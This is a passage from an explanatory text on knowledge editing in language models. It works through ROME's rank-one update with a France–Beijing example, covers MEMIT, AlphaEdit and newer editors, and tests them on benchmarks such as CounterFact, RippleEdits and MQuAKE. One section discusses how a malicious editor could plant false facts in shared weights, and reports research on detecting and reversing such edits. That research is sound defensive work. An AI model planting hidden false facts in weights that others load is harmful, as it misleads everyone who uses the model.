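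The column v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the output the editor wants for France and the matrix's current output. The row (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ is a detector whose product with an incoming key determines how much of the gap the MLP adds for that key. The matrix C records how heavily the stored keys use each direction, and multiplying by its inverse makes the detector less sensitive to directions that many keys share. The denominator, a single number, scales the detector so that France's own key receives the whole gap.

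The update is a column times a row, which makes it a matrix of rank one and gives Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) its name. In GPT-2 XL, the update can change all of the roughly ten million entries in W, but 8,000 numbers are enough to describe it. The keys stored during training are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

In an invented example, keys and outputs have only two numbers each. The first output number pushes the model toward "Paris" and the second toward "Beijing". France's key is (1, 1), where the first number is active for countries in general and the second mostly for France. The matrix W has the rows (0, 3) and (0, 0), so its output for France is (3, 0), or "Paris". The editor wants v\* = (0, 3), or "Beijing". C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, because the first number is much more active in the stored keys.

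1. The gap is (0, 3) − (3, 0) = (−3, 3).
2. The detector is C⁻¹k\* = (1/4, 1).
3. The denominator is 1/4 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1.25, and dividing the detector by it gives (0.2, 0.8).
4. The gap times this row is a matrix with the rows (−0.6, −2.4) and (0.6, 2.4).
5. Adding it to W gives Ŵ, with the rows (−0.6, 0.6) and (0.6, 2.4).

For France, Ŵ now gives (0, 3), as intended. Germany's key is (1, 0) because it shares only the general country number with France's. Germany's output was (0, 0) and is now (−0.6, 0.6), a slight push toward "Beijing". If the editor had ignored C and used France's key as the detector, the push would have been (−1.5, 1.5). Correcting for shared directions reduces the side effect on Germany but doesn't remove it, because the two keys overlap.

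### ROME's original scores

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 invented facts. Each record has a false statement to install, two rewordings of it, and ten prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer is true and should stay. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more likely than the old one. The neighborhood score is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer is still more likely. The table gives these two scores and the score on rewordings, in percent.

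| Model and method | Efficacy | Rewordings | Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
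| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

ROME was a clear advance in 2022. Ordinary fine-tuning installed the new fact but also applied it to neighboring subjects, while limited fine-tuning spared the neighbors but often failed on a reworded question. ROME did well at installing the fact, sparing the neighbors, and handling reworded questions. However, the efficacy standard, which tests whether the fact was installed, is lenient. Unedited GPT-2 XL already passes it in more than a fifth of cases.

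Fifteen volunteers also compared text from models edited with ROME and with limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent.

Each of these scores comes from a model with a single edit, but bringing a model up to date means changing thousands of facts.

### MEMIT writes many facts into several layers

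Repeating ROME doesn't work for 10,000 edits. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) used it to write 10,000 real facts from the question-answering dataset zsRE into GPT-J, one after another. Afterward, the model correctly answered 21.0% of the edited questions, down from 26.4% before editing. Its accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27.0% to 0.9%.

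Their own method, MEMIT, handles all the facts in one calculation. Let K₁ hold the keys of the new facts, and let the columns of R be their gaps. The update is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ is the same kind of statistic as C in ROME, multiplied by a weight that says how much the old keys count. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the two methods as versions of one objective. ROME requires the new key to produce its value exactly, while MEMIT adds the errors on the new facts to the errors on the old ones and minimizes the sum. This makes the solution a compromise. In the two-number example, with C₀ equal to C, MEMIT would move France's output only 56% of the way, to (1.33, 1.67), so "Beijing" would barely beat "Paris". The push on Germany would also shrink, from 0.6 to 0.33.

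MEMIT makes up for some of this by sharing the work among several layers. In GPT-J, causal tracing pointed to layers 3 through 8, and the edit proceeds as follows:

1. For each fact, find a vector that, in place of the residual-stream vector at the subject's last token after layer 8, makes the model give the new answer.
2. Update the matrix in layer 3 so that its MLP supplies about a sixth of the required change for every fact.
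3. Run the model again, because the altered layer has changed the keys in the layers above it. Then have layer 4 supply a fifth of what is still missing, layer 5 a quarter, and so on up to layer 8, which supplies the rest.

After 10,000 zsRE facts were edited into its weights, GPT-J answered 96.7% of the edited questions correctly. Its accuracy on unrelated questions was 26.6%, almost the same as before the edits. Simple fine-tuning reached 69.6% on the edited questions and 24.1% on the unrelated ones.

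### AlphaEdit keeps the update out of directions in use

MEMIT still has to balance storing new facts against preserving old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *AlphaEdit* that editing methods usually favor the new facts too much, so the model's internal vectors drift from their original distribution as edits accumulate. AlphaEdit avoids this conflict by changing the weights only in directions that the stored keys hardly use.

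A matrix has as many input directions as there are numbers in a key. If none of the stored keys has any component along some direction, changing how W treats that direction can't alter the output for any of them. Such directions make up the null space of the stored keys. Fang and colleagues collect the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which are perpendicular directions, each with a number (its eigenvalue) for how strongly the keys use it. In practice no eigenvalue is exactly zero, so they keep the directions with eigenvalues up to 0.01. If Û has these directions as its columns, then P = ÛÛᵀ is a matrix that removes everything else from a vector, and the update becomes

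Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

Here Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits so that a new edit doesn't undo them, and the identity matrix I keeps the update from growing too large. The projection replaces MEMIT's term for the stored keys. P depends only on the model, so the editor computes it once.

Suppose that no stored key in the small example used the second number. P would then delete the first number from the detector, and Germany's output would not change. The second number would still push France's output toward "Beijing". This method could not edit a subject whose key lay entirely in the directions that other facts use. If the key depends only on the subject, as it does in ROME and MEMIT, France has nearly the same key whether the question is about its capital or its currency. A projection that protected that key completely would block the edit, so AlphaEdit can shield other countries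 from a change to France's capital, but probably not the fact that France uses the euro.

### After thousands of edits

Fang and colleagues tested the methods on Llama 3 8B after 2,000 CounterFact edits in sequence. The scores are in percent.

| Method | Efficacy | Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 67.9 |

AlphaEdit is far ahead, but its neighborhood score still falls by more than 20 points. Fang and colleagues prove that the projection leaves preserved knowledge unchanged, but the proof covers only the sampled keys and directions with eigenvalues of exactly zero, and a real model meets neither condition perfectly. MEMIT's result depends heavily on the model. On GPT-J, its efficacy was 98.6% after the same number of edits.

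*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that when GPT-J was edited one CounterFact record at a time, the neighborhood score declined steadily under both ROME and MEMIT. ROME installed each new fact perfectly until the model broke down. MEMIT was slightly less reliable on new facts but forgot only a little over a third as many old edits. Single edits that wreck the model were also less of a problem for MEMIT.

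The 2026 evidence goes much further, to about 20,000 edits in batches of 100, and it is harsh on both MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, compared eight editors on four datasets. These are some of the efficacy scores for Llama 3 8B Instruct, in percent:

| Method | ZsRE | FEVER | WikiBigEdit | UltraEditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 36.8 | 0.0 | 24.9 | 27.3 |
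| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.1 | 6.4 | 63.2 | 4.5 |
| UltraEdit | 90.1 | 95.4 | 79.6 | 85.7 |
| StableEdit | 90.6 | 97.9 | 81.2 | 88.9 |

On Mistral 7B, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both scored 0.00 on every dataset, for edited and unrelated questions alike, so the edited models no longer worked. MEMIT also scored zero on GPT-J with zsRE, although it had reached 96.7% there when it wrote 10,000 zsRE facts at once. Whether the facts are written together or in batches evidently matters a great deal, because each batch changes a matrix that earlier batches have already distorted.

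UltraEdit and StableEdit belong to a newer family of methods that doesn't search for v\*. For each fact, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output, which shows how the output should move, and use it in place of the gap. Before solving for the update, they subtract the running average of all the gradients so far and rescale by their running spread. Ma and colleagues call this step lifelong normalization and attribute the methods' stability to it. Gradients from different edits share a component that would otherwise push the matrix the same way in every batch. Subtracting the average makes the updates for unrelated facts nearly perpendicular, so they interfere less. The estimate of the average improves with each batch, which would explain the odd finding that edits late in a sequence worked better after the earlier edits than when the editor started in the middle.

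When Ma and colleagues removed the normalization from StableEdit on Mistral, the method's efficacy on WikiBigEdit dropped from 78.9% to 39.1%, the same as the unedited model's. The update had become too small to change anything, so normalization seems to affect the size of the edits as well as their direction.

StableEdit's efficacy was still 71% to 75% after 500,000 edits to each of three models. The edited models also scored higher on unrelated questions than the unedited ones, with Mistral's score rising from 41.6% to 56.5%. Preserving old answers can't raise a score, so the edits must also have taught the models something general, perhaps the form of answer that the dataset expects. Ma and colleagues developed StableEdit, so independent tests would be welcome. These runs also provide little evidence about whether editing one attribute of a country changes its others, because the specificity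 questions concern unrelated facts.

### Editing where tracing points, and elsewhere

Meng and colleagues also used ROME to argue about where a model stores facts. They had traced facts to the middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token, and they took it as confirmation that the facts are stored there when edits worked best at about the same place. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked the link between tracing and editing success for each fact, instead of comparing averages over many facts.

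They used GPT-J and 652 CounterFact facts that it already knew. For each one, they ran causal tracing with windows of five MLP layers and took the largest effect at each layer. Many facts peaked well outside the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers and measured the result with a rewrite score,

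rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

where P is the probability of the new answer. The score is 1 if the edit raises this probability all the way to 1, and 0 if it changes nothing.

If a fact is easiest to change where it is stored, edits should work better at layers with a strong tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was near zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions, in which the layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the rewrite score and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, 0.1 percentage points more than the layer alone.

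Part of this result reflects how well ROME works. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last. When nearly every edit succeeds, no measurement can do much to predict which ones will. But the result was similar for rewordings, where success varied more. The layer explained only 27.9% of the variation in ROME's scores on rewordings, and tracing added only 2.4 percentage points.

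Hase and colleagues then considered that replacing a fact may be the wrong test, and tried four other editing problems, each with four methods. In terms of France, the five problems are:

- Error injection makes the model answer "Beijing", as in ordinary editing.
- Tracing reversal makes it give whatever it answers when noise has corrupted the word "France".
- Fact erasure lowers the probability of "Paris".
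- Fact amplification raises the probability of "Paris" further.
- Fact forcing makes the model answer "Paris" even when noise has corrupted "France", which is very close to what causal tracing itself does.

The table shows how many percentage points of the variation in the rewrite score tracing explains beyond the choice of layer.

| Problem | Fine-tuning, 1 layer | Fine-tuning, 5 layers | ROME | MEMIT, 5 layers |
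|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tracing reversal | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Fact erasure | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fact amplification | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fact forcing | 2.7 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The layer alone explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average. Tracing helped most with fact forcing, the problem built to resemble it, where it added at most 3.2 percentage points. Always editing an early-to-middle layer would still have worked better than choosing the layer by tracing. The conclusion also held on GPT-2 XL, on the zsRE dataset, when the researchers found the important layers by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them, and for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. The experiments don't cover models larger than GPT-J or facts more complicated than a subject, a relation and an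 object.

They also sampled descriptions from the unedited model with prompts like "France is a" and measured how much less likely the same text became after an edit. Edits in later layers generally reduced its likelihood less, although edits in earlier layers did better on the other measures. The best layer for installing "Beijing" may therefore not be the best one for preserving the model's description of France.

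Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can work in a layer where tracing finds little of the fact because it overrides information from other layers. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough addition in one layer can outweigh what five or ten others contribute. They conclude that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could hold any fact. Both groups cite the same 2021 study of layer order in the language model BERT, but Meng and colleagues cite it to claim that the order hardly matters, while Hase and colleagues cite it to claim that arbitrary swaps do great damage.

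A successful edit in layer 6 shows that layer 6 can make the model answer "Beijing". It is very weak evidence that "Paris" was stored there before, and the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues describe would weaken it further. Hase and colleagues still think causal tracing shows where the vectors carry information about a fact, and they point out that ROME does work better at the last subject token, as tracing suggested. They think tracing and editing answer different questions. I think they are right, which means Meng and colleagues' edits can't confirm their tracing results as they had hoped.

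### What lasts, and how to undo it

The search for v\* shows how closely weight edits and activation edits are related. Once v\* is found, a researcher could overwrite the MLP's output at "France" with it in every run and get almost the same answers that ROME gives. In an activation edit, though, the researcher or a rule chooses the prompt, layer and position where the change applies. After a weight edit, the detector applies the change to any key that resembles France's, even when nobody intended it.

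| | Activation edit | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | One run, unless software repeats it | Until someone changes the weights again |
| Which prompts it affects | Those the researcher chooses | Every prompt, in proportion to how strongly its keys match the detector |
| How to undo it | Stop intervening | Restore the old matrix or subtract the update |
| Who gets it | Whoever runs the altered computation | Everyone who loads the model |

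Whoever edits a model's weights can easily undo the edit with a saved copy of the old matrix, or with the column and row that make up a ROME update. Someone who downloads the edited model has neither, and may not know it was edited. Because a malicious editor could spread false claims this way, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, tried to detect and reverse edits from the altered weights alone.

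Youssef and colleagues first tried to identify the answer that an edit had installed. They made several hundred ROME edits, inserted each edited matrix into the model, and trained the other weights of the same layer until the model output the installed answer in response to five meaningless tokens. On edits not used in training, Llama 3 8B output the right answer in 96.5% of cases, and in 91.2% when the edit concerned a type of relation missing from the training set. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 91.2% and 87.5%. The researchers attribute this accuracy mainly to overfitting, since an edit makes its new answer far more likely than an ordinary fact would be.

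Youssef and colleagues reverse an edit using singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size. A ROME update is itself a large rank-one matrix, so it should show up among the first pieces. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece was nearly identical to the update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several pieces. They delete the largest pieces and count the reversal as successful if the model's next token is the one it gave before the edit.

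| Model | Pieces deleted | Original answer restored (%) | Edited answer remains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10 | 62.9 | 27.4 |

Removing the edit is evidently easier than restoring the old answer, and the edited answer survives more often in the two newer models. On Llama 3, the reversed model did about as well as the edited one on six standard language tasks. This doesn't show how either model compares with the original, but a direct comparison of next-token probabilities suggests that most of the edit's effect was gone.

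The same deletions give a rough test of whether a matrix has been edited. Youssef and colleagues deleted between zero and fifteen pieces and counted how many different continuations the model gave for the same text. GPT-J gave 1.37 on average with unedited weights and 2.46 with edited ones. The gap was smaller in Llama 3 (1.36 against 1.84), so a single altered fact may be hard to spot there. These models had one edit each, though Youssef and colleagues report that the reversal also works after batches of edits and after successive ones. It can fail completely on individual facts. After an edit that made Nissan the creator of the BMW 5 Series, Qwen2.5 still answered "Nissan" with the thirteen largest pieces deleted.

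## Reworded questions and facts that follow from the edit

An editor who installs (France, capital, Beijing) usually works from one prompt, but the fact can come up in many others, from near copies of the edited sentence to prompts that never mention France.

| Question | Answer from a consistent model | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| "France's capital city is" | Beijing | Rewording |
| "La capitale de la France est" | Pékin | Another language |
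| "The capital of the French Republic is" | Beijing | An alias of the subject |
| "Beijing is the capital of" | France (China also remains true) | Reversal |
| "The river through the capital of France is the" | Yongding, not Seine | Two steps, starting from France |
| "The capital of Victor Hugo's native country is" | Beijing | Two steps, arriving at France |
| "The currency of France is the" | euro | An unrelated fact about France |

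The river answer assumes that Beijing stays where it is, and critics of knowledge editing doubt that the edit settles even that.

### Rewordings, aliases and other languages

Most weight edits still work well when the question is reworded. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests four methods on EVOKE, a benchmark of invented facts. One of them, MEND, trains a second network to turn the gradient from fine-tuning into a more local weight change.

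| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: edited prompt | Llama 3.1 8B: rewording | Mistral 7B: edited prompt | Mistral 7B: rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 6.0 | 8.5 | 12.7 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 77.6 | 95.3 | 67.5 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 95.1 |
| MEMIT | 100.0 | 99.4 | 98.9 | 95.8 |

These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because each rewording still names the subject, and a model that answered "Beijing" after any mention of France would pass every one. A model edited with MEMIT often behaves much like this. When Ye and colleagues asked about a different attribute of the edited subject, Llama 3.1 8B rated the new answer above the correct one in 73% of cases after a MEMIT edit and 57% after a ROME edit, compared with 2% before editing. In the France example, this error would mean rating "Beijing" above "euro" as the country's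 currency.

Part of this comes from an engineering choice that later methods copied from ROME and MEMIT. The search for the new value vector takes very large steps (a learning rate of 0.5) and then shrinks the vector if it has grown too long. Ye and colleagues found that the resulting vectors were still far from the model's normal range, and that lowering the learning rate to 0.01 brought them back into it. With this one change, MEMIT did better on every measure in their comparison than MEMIT-LTI, a variant that adds three sets of constraints to reduce this kind of overfitting.

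Rewording scores also fall as edits accumulate. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, made 2,000 CounterFact edits in sequence and, with each edit, gave each method some related facts to change or protect. On Llama 3 8B, the rewording score was 57.6% for ROME, 61.5% for MEMIT and 93.6% for AlphaEdit. If the score counts how often the model finds the new answer more likely than the old one, as in the original CounterFact tests, a model choosing between them at random would score about 50%. On zsRE, ROME's rewording score was only 1.8%, which suggests that the edits broke the model.

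The answers in CounterFact are also unusually short. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that 20,534 of the 20,877 answers are a single token for Llama 3. They also found that editing works less well as the answer gets longer, especially in masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks in any order instead of writing from left to right. Changing France's capital to Kuala Lumpur might therefore work less well than changing it to Beijing, which is a shorter answer.

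ROME and MEMIT store the new value under a key computed at the subject's last token, so an edit carries over to an alias or a translation only if the model produces a similar key for that name by the edited layer. The shared spelling of "France" in English and French should help, but German "Frankreich" has much less in common with it. After a ROME edit to GPT-2 changed the answer about where cheese comes from, the answer for "fromage" stayed the same. This is only one example, from a small model that has seen little French, and newer multilingual models may do better.

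### The reversed question after a ROME edit

ROME changes the output of one MLP in proportion to how well an incoming key matches its detector for France. The prompt "Beijing is the capital of" doesn't contain France, so the detector's product with the key should be close to zero at each position. The edited matrix then gives nearly the same output as before, and the model continues with "China".

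Suppose the key at "Beijing" in the earlier two-number example is (0.1, 0). Its dot product with the detector, (0.2, 0.8), is 0.02, so the MLP adds only 0.02 × (−3, 3) = (−0.06, 0.06). A stronger match would not make the model output "France", because the column that ROME writes pushes the model toward "Beijing".

The same thing happens with the best-known example, an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. After the edit, GPT-2 places the tower in Rome when the prompt names the tower, but a prompt about Rome's sights that doesn't mention it gets much the same continuation as before. MEMIT and AlphaEdit also use subject keys, so they should have the same problem.

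A second edit, with Beijing as the subject and France as the object, would fix the answer to the reversed question, but it would also replace "China", which is still a correct answer after the first edit.

### RippleEdits

Cohen and colleagues built the RippleEdits benchmark to test consequences like these. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database of subject–relation–object triples, and wrote templates and logical rules by hand for 54 relations. The benchmark has three parts:

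- Recent has 2,000 facts that Wikidata editors had changed in a 250-day window after July 2022, so the models of the time were unlikely to know them.
- Random has 1,000 false facts, with subjects from ten levels of popularity.
- Popular has 1,000 false facts about subjects whose Wikipedia pages were among the most viewed.

The abstract gives a total of 5,000 edits, but the parts add up to 4,000. For the false facts, the new object comes from another triple with the same relation, so a country's false capital is always a city. Each edit comes with 19 to 27 test questions on average, covering six criteria. The notation r ∘ r′ means two relations applied one after the other, such as "the river of the capital of".

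1. Logical generalization covers rules that relations obey. Sibling is symmetric and location is transitive, so if Rome moves to France, the Colosseum moves too.
2. Compositionality I goes through the new object. If (Paris, river, Seine) and (Beijing, river, Yongding) are facts, then (France, capital ∘ river, Seine) should become (France, capital ∘ river, Yongding).
3. Compositionality II starts from another entity and arrives at the edited subject, as the Victor Hugo question does.
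4. Subject aliasing uses another name for the subject.
5. Preservation applies only to relations with several objects, such as sibling, so it has no use in the France example.
6. Relation specificity asks about attributes that the edit should leave alone, such as France's currency.

In a manual check of 200 questions, all were meaningful and 98.5% were grammatical. Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had taken effect and only questions that the unedited model could answer.

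Across the models, ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged between 38% and 66%. Aliases caused little trouble, with at least 86.8% in every setting. The other criteria went much worse on GPT-2 XL (percent correct, averaged over the three parts):

| Criterion | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 26.5 | 29.0 | 39.1 |
| Compositionality I | 37.9 | 35.3 | 17.0 |
| Compositionality II | 37.7 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
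| Relation specificity | 37.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |

After a ROME edit, the model failed the relation specificity test more than 60% of the time, even though passing only requires keeping an answer it already gave.

ROME did worse on logical generalization when the edited subject was popular. On GPT-J, it scored 53.8% on the Random part and 5.5% on the Popular part. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular entities have more facts attached to them, so more facts need updating after an edit. France is a very popular entity. However, the logical generalization criterion covers other rules as well as reversals, so these scores don't give a failure rate for reversed questions alone.

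The two kinds of two-step question should fail for different reasons. In the river question, the edited MLP receives France's key and adds a vector that ROME chose to make the model output "Beijing". The model then has to look up a river from that vector, and ROME's search didn't test whether the vector works for this. The Victor Hugo question doesn't name France, so the model has to infer it. By then the computation has probably passed the edited layer (layer 6 of 28 in GPT-J), so the edit doesn't affect the answer. If this explanation is right, the Hugo question should be harder, but ROME's two compositionality scores on GPT-2 XL, 37.9% and 37.7%, are almost identical. Either the explanation is incomplete or averaging over so many relations hides the difference.

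### MQuAKE and longer chains

*MQuAKE* (2023) concentrates on questions that take two, three or four steps to answer. Zhong, Wu and colleagues sampled chains of facts from Wikidata in which the object of one fact is the subject of the next, and changed one or more facts in each chain. They then used ChatGPT to write three versions of a question about the whole chain, and a model passed if it answered any of them correctly.

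In one example, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film character WALL-E and move the headquarters of the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The question is which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters in. The edits change the answer from Emeryville, where the film studio Pixar is based, to Beijing. To reach the new answer, the model must combine both edits with the unedited fact that Watt worked for the university.

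The main dataset has 9,218 such questions with invented edits, and Zhong and colleagues ran their experiments on 3,000 of them. These are the results for GPT-J in percent. The third column shows the percentage of chains for which the model could recall every fact, including the edited ones.

| Method | Edited facts recalled | All single facts recalled | Multi-step question | Multi-step, reasoning written out |
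|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited (old answers) | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After a MEMIT edit, the model recalled every fact in the chain in 91.3% of cases but correctly answered only 7.0% of the questions that required combining them. The unedited model recalled all the facts and answered 40.5%. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from combining facts, but editing lowered accuracy by another 33.5 points.

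For ROME, writing out the reasoning raised the score from 7.4% to 19.9%. That makes sense if the edit responds to the subject's name. Once the model has written "Victor Hugo's native country is France", the next step is a question about France's capital, so the edited matrix then receives France's key.

A second dataset uses real changes, such as Rishi Sunak replacing Boris Johnson as British prime minister. Zhong and colleagues found these changes by comparing copies of Wikidata from April 2021 and April 2023. ROME and MEMIT installed the new facts perfectly, but when GPT-J answered multi-step questions without writing out its reasoning, its accuracy fell from 34.3% before the edits to 0.3% after. With MEND, accuracy was 16.0% without written reasoning and 38.2% with it.

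### Stating the new fact in the prompt

The simplest alternative to editing is to leave the model unchanged and state the new fact before the question. Cohen and colleagues used prompts of the form "Imagine that Beijing would have been the capital of France." This method scored higher than ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on the original LLaMA 7B. On the Popular part, LLaMA scored 57.2% for logical generalization with the prompt and 22.0% after a ROME edit. For relation specificity, the scores were 78.0% and 20.6%. GPT-3, whose weights outsiders can't edit, averaged between 78% and 90% on the three parts with the prompt.

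A prompt stating the new capital has an advantage on the currency question in particular. It leaves the model's stored facts about France unchanged, and the attention heads can give little or no weight to the sentence about the capital when the question is about money. After a ROME edit, the MLP adds its new vector at every mention of France, including in questions about its currency.

The two approaches also fail differently. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures of each by hand. On LLaMA, 71% of the prompt's failures were refusals such as "unknown" or "a mystery", compared with 45% of ROME's. The model kept its old answer in only 11% of the prompt's failures and 20.5% of ROME's, so in most failures the edit changed the answer, but not to the right one.

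Cohen and colleagues put the relevant fact into every prompt, which is convenient in a test and less so in practice. Someone with 3,000 edits needs a way to find the right one. Zhong and colleagues built such a system, MeLLo, which keeps the edits as sentences in an external memory:

1. The model splits the question into steps and writes the first, for example "What is Victor Hugo's native country?"
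2. It gives a tentative answer from its own weights, "France".
3. A search program finds the stored edit closest to that step.
4. The model checks whether the edit contradicts its answer, and changes the answer if it does.
5. The model writes the next step, "What is the capital of France?", where the search should find the new fact and change "Paris" to "Beijing".

With the edits for one question applied at a time, MeLLo correctly answered 38.9% of the invented-fact questions on GPT-J, and MEMIT with written reasoning answered 11.8%. With the edits for all 3,000 questions applied at once, MeLLo fell to 14.2% and MEMIT to 5.4%. On the stronger GPT-3.5, MeLLo scored 52.1% with one question's edits and 30.9% with all of them. MeLLo's drop as its memory grows suggests that its search often returns the wrong edit, or that the model misjudges whether an edit is relevant.

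### Newer models and newer tests

Ye and colleagues argue that the usual tests miss much of what edited models can do, because they require the model to complete a long sentence with the answer immediately. People normally ask a chat model questions, and it can work through the steps before answering. So they edited models with existing methods and asked multi-step questions as ordinary chat messages, without telling the models to reason. A second language model scored the answers from 0 to 5 for agreement with the new fact, and the researchers rescaled the scores to be out of 100.

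| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 17.8 | 16.6 |
| MEND | 9.6 | 21.6 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 64.6 |
| MEMIT | 52.0 | 57.6 |

On Qwen3.5 9B, the newest model in the test, ROME scored 65.8 on average, with full marks for 56.7% of the answers and zero for 24.2%. Among the correct answers, 81.3% worked through the steps in order, so the edit seems to help mostly by supplying the answer to a one-step question partway through the text. Written reasoning had the same effect on GPT-J in 2023, but it was much weaker.

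The models that produced these scores preferred the new answer on most other questions about the subject after a MEMIT edit, so the scores don't show that the edits left the rest of the models' knowledge intact. Ye and colleagues also credit the gains to the models' general ability, because MEMIT's score rises from 47 to about 61 across four models of increasing strength. That trend is plausible, but four models from three families are thin evidence for it.

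Huang, Liu and colleagues went the other way and gave the editor more work. For each of 839 edits from the Popular part of RippleEdits, they listed facts that should change with it and facts that should stay, and every method received the list along with the edit. They then applied the edits in sequence, so their scores aren't comparable with those of Cohen and colleagues. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, in percent, including their own method, JNO:

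| Method | The edit itself | Logical generalization | Reasoning | Aliases | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.3 | 53.8 | 37.3 | 58.2 | 36.1 |
| MEMIT | 95.2 | 58.3 | 38.9 | 61.1 | 43.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 60.5 | 43.2 | 62.6 | 55.7 |
| SAKE | 99.1 | 62.5 | 49.3 | 66.4 | 58.7 |
| JNO | 96.2 | 72.1 | 58.2 | 73.3 | 72.4 |

Even with a list of the consequences, the older methods get many of them wrong. JNO does better by choosing the new value vectors for all the facts together. With kᵢ as the key of fact i, vᵢ as its new value and oᵢ\* as its new answer, it minimizes

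Σᵢ −log P(oᵢ\* | vᵢ) + α Σᵢ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σᵢ<ⱼ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

The first term makes each new answer likely. The second keeps the change to the MLP's output small, especially when dᵢ is large, which means the key resembles that of a fact the edit should protect. In the third, sᵢⱼ is large when two facts have similar keys. This pulls their values together, because one matrix can't easily send nearly identical inputs to very different outputs. Before changing any weights, JNO also checks whether the planned values still produce the intended answers, and it abandoned the 3.7% of edits that failed this check. Those edits still count as requests in the table, so the gains don't come from leaving out hard cases.

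The derivation behind the second term has the same limitation as AlphaEdit's projection. If the edit must leave the output for a protected key exactly unchanged, the largest allowed change for the edited key shrinks toward zero as the two keys become parallel. The keys for France's capital and France's currency are nearly the same.

### Which changes should follow

The editor in the JNO experiments needs someone to list the right consequences first. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that there is often no right list. One of the twelve open problems they set out, the problem of many possible worlds, applies directly to ripple effects. If someone learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both something else. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the prime minister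 might live in many other places, and there is little reason to prefer any of them.

The France edit has the same problem. At least three different events could make "The capital of France is Beijing" true:

| Question | The border moved, and Beijing is now French | The city moved to France | The French government moved to Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country where Beijing lies | France | France | China |
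| Continent of France's capital | Asia | Europe | Asia |
| River through France's capital | Yongding | A river in France | Yongding |
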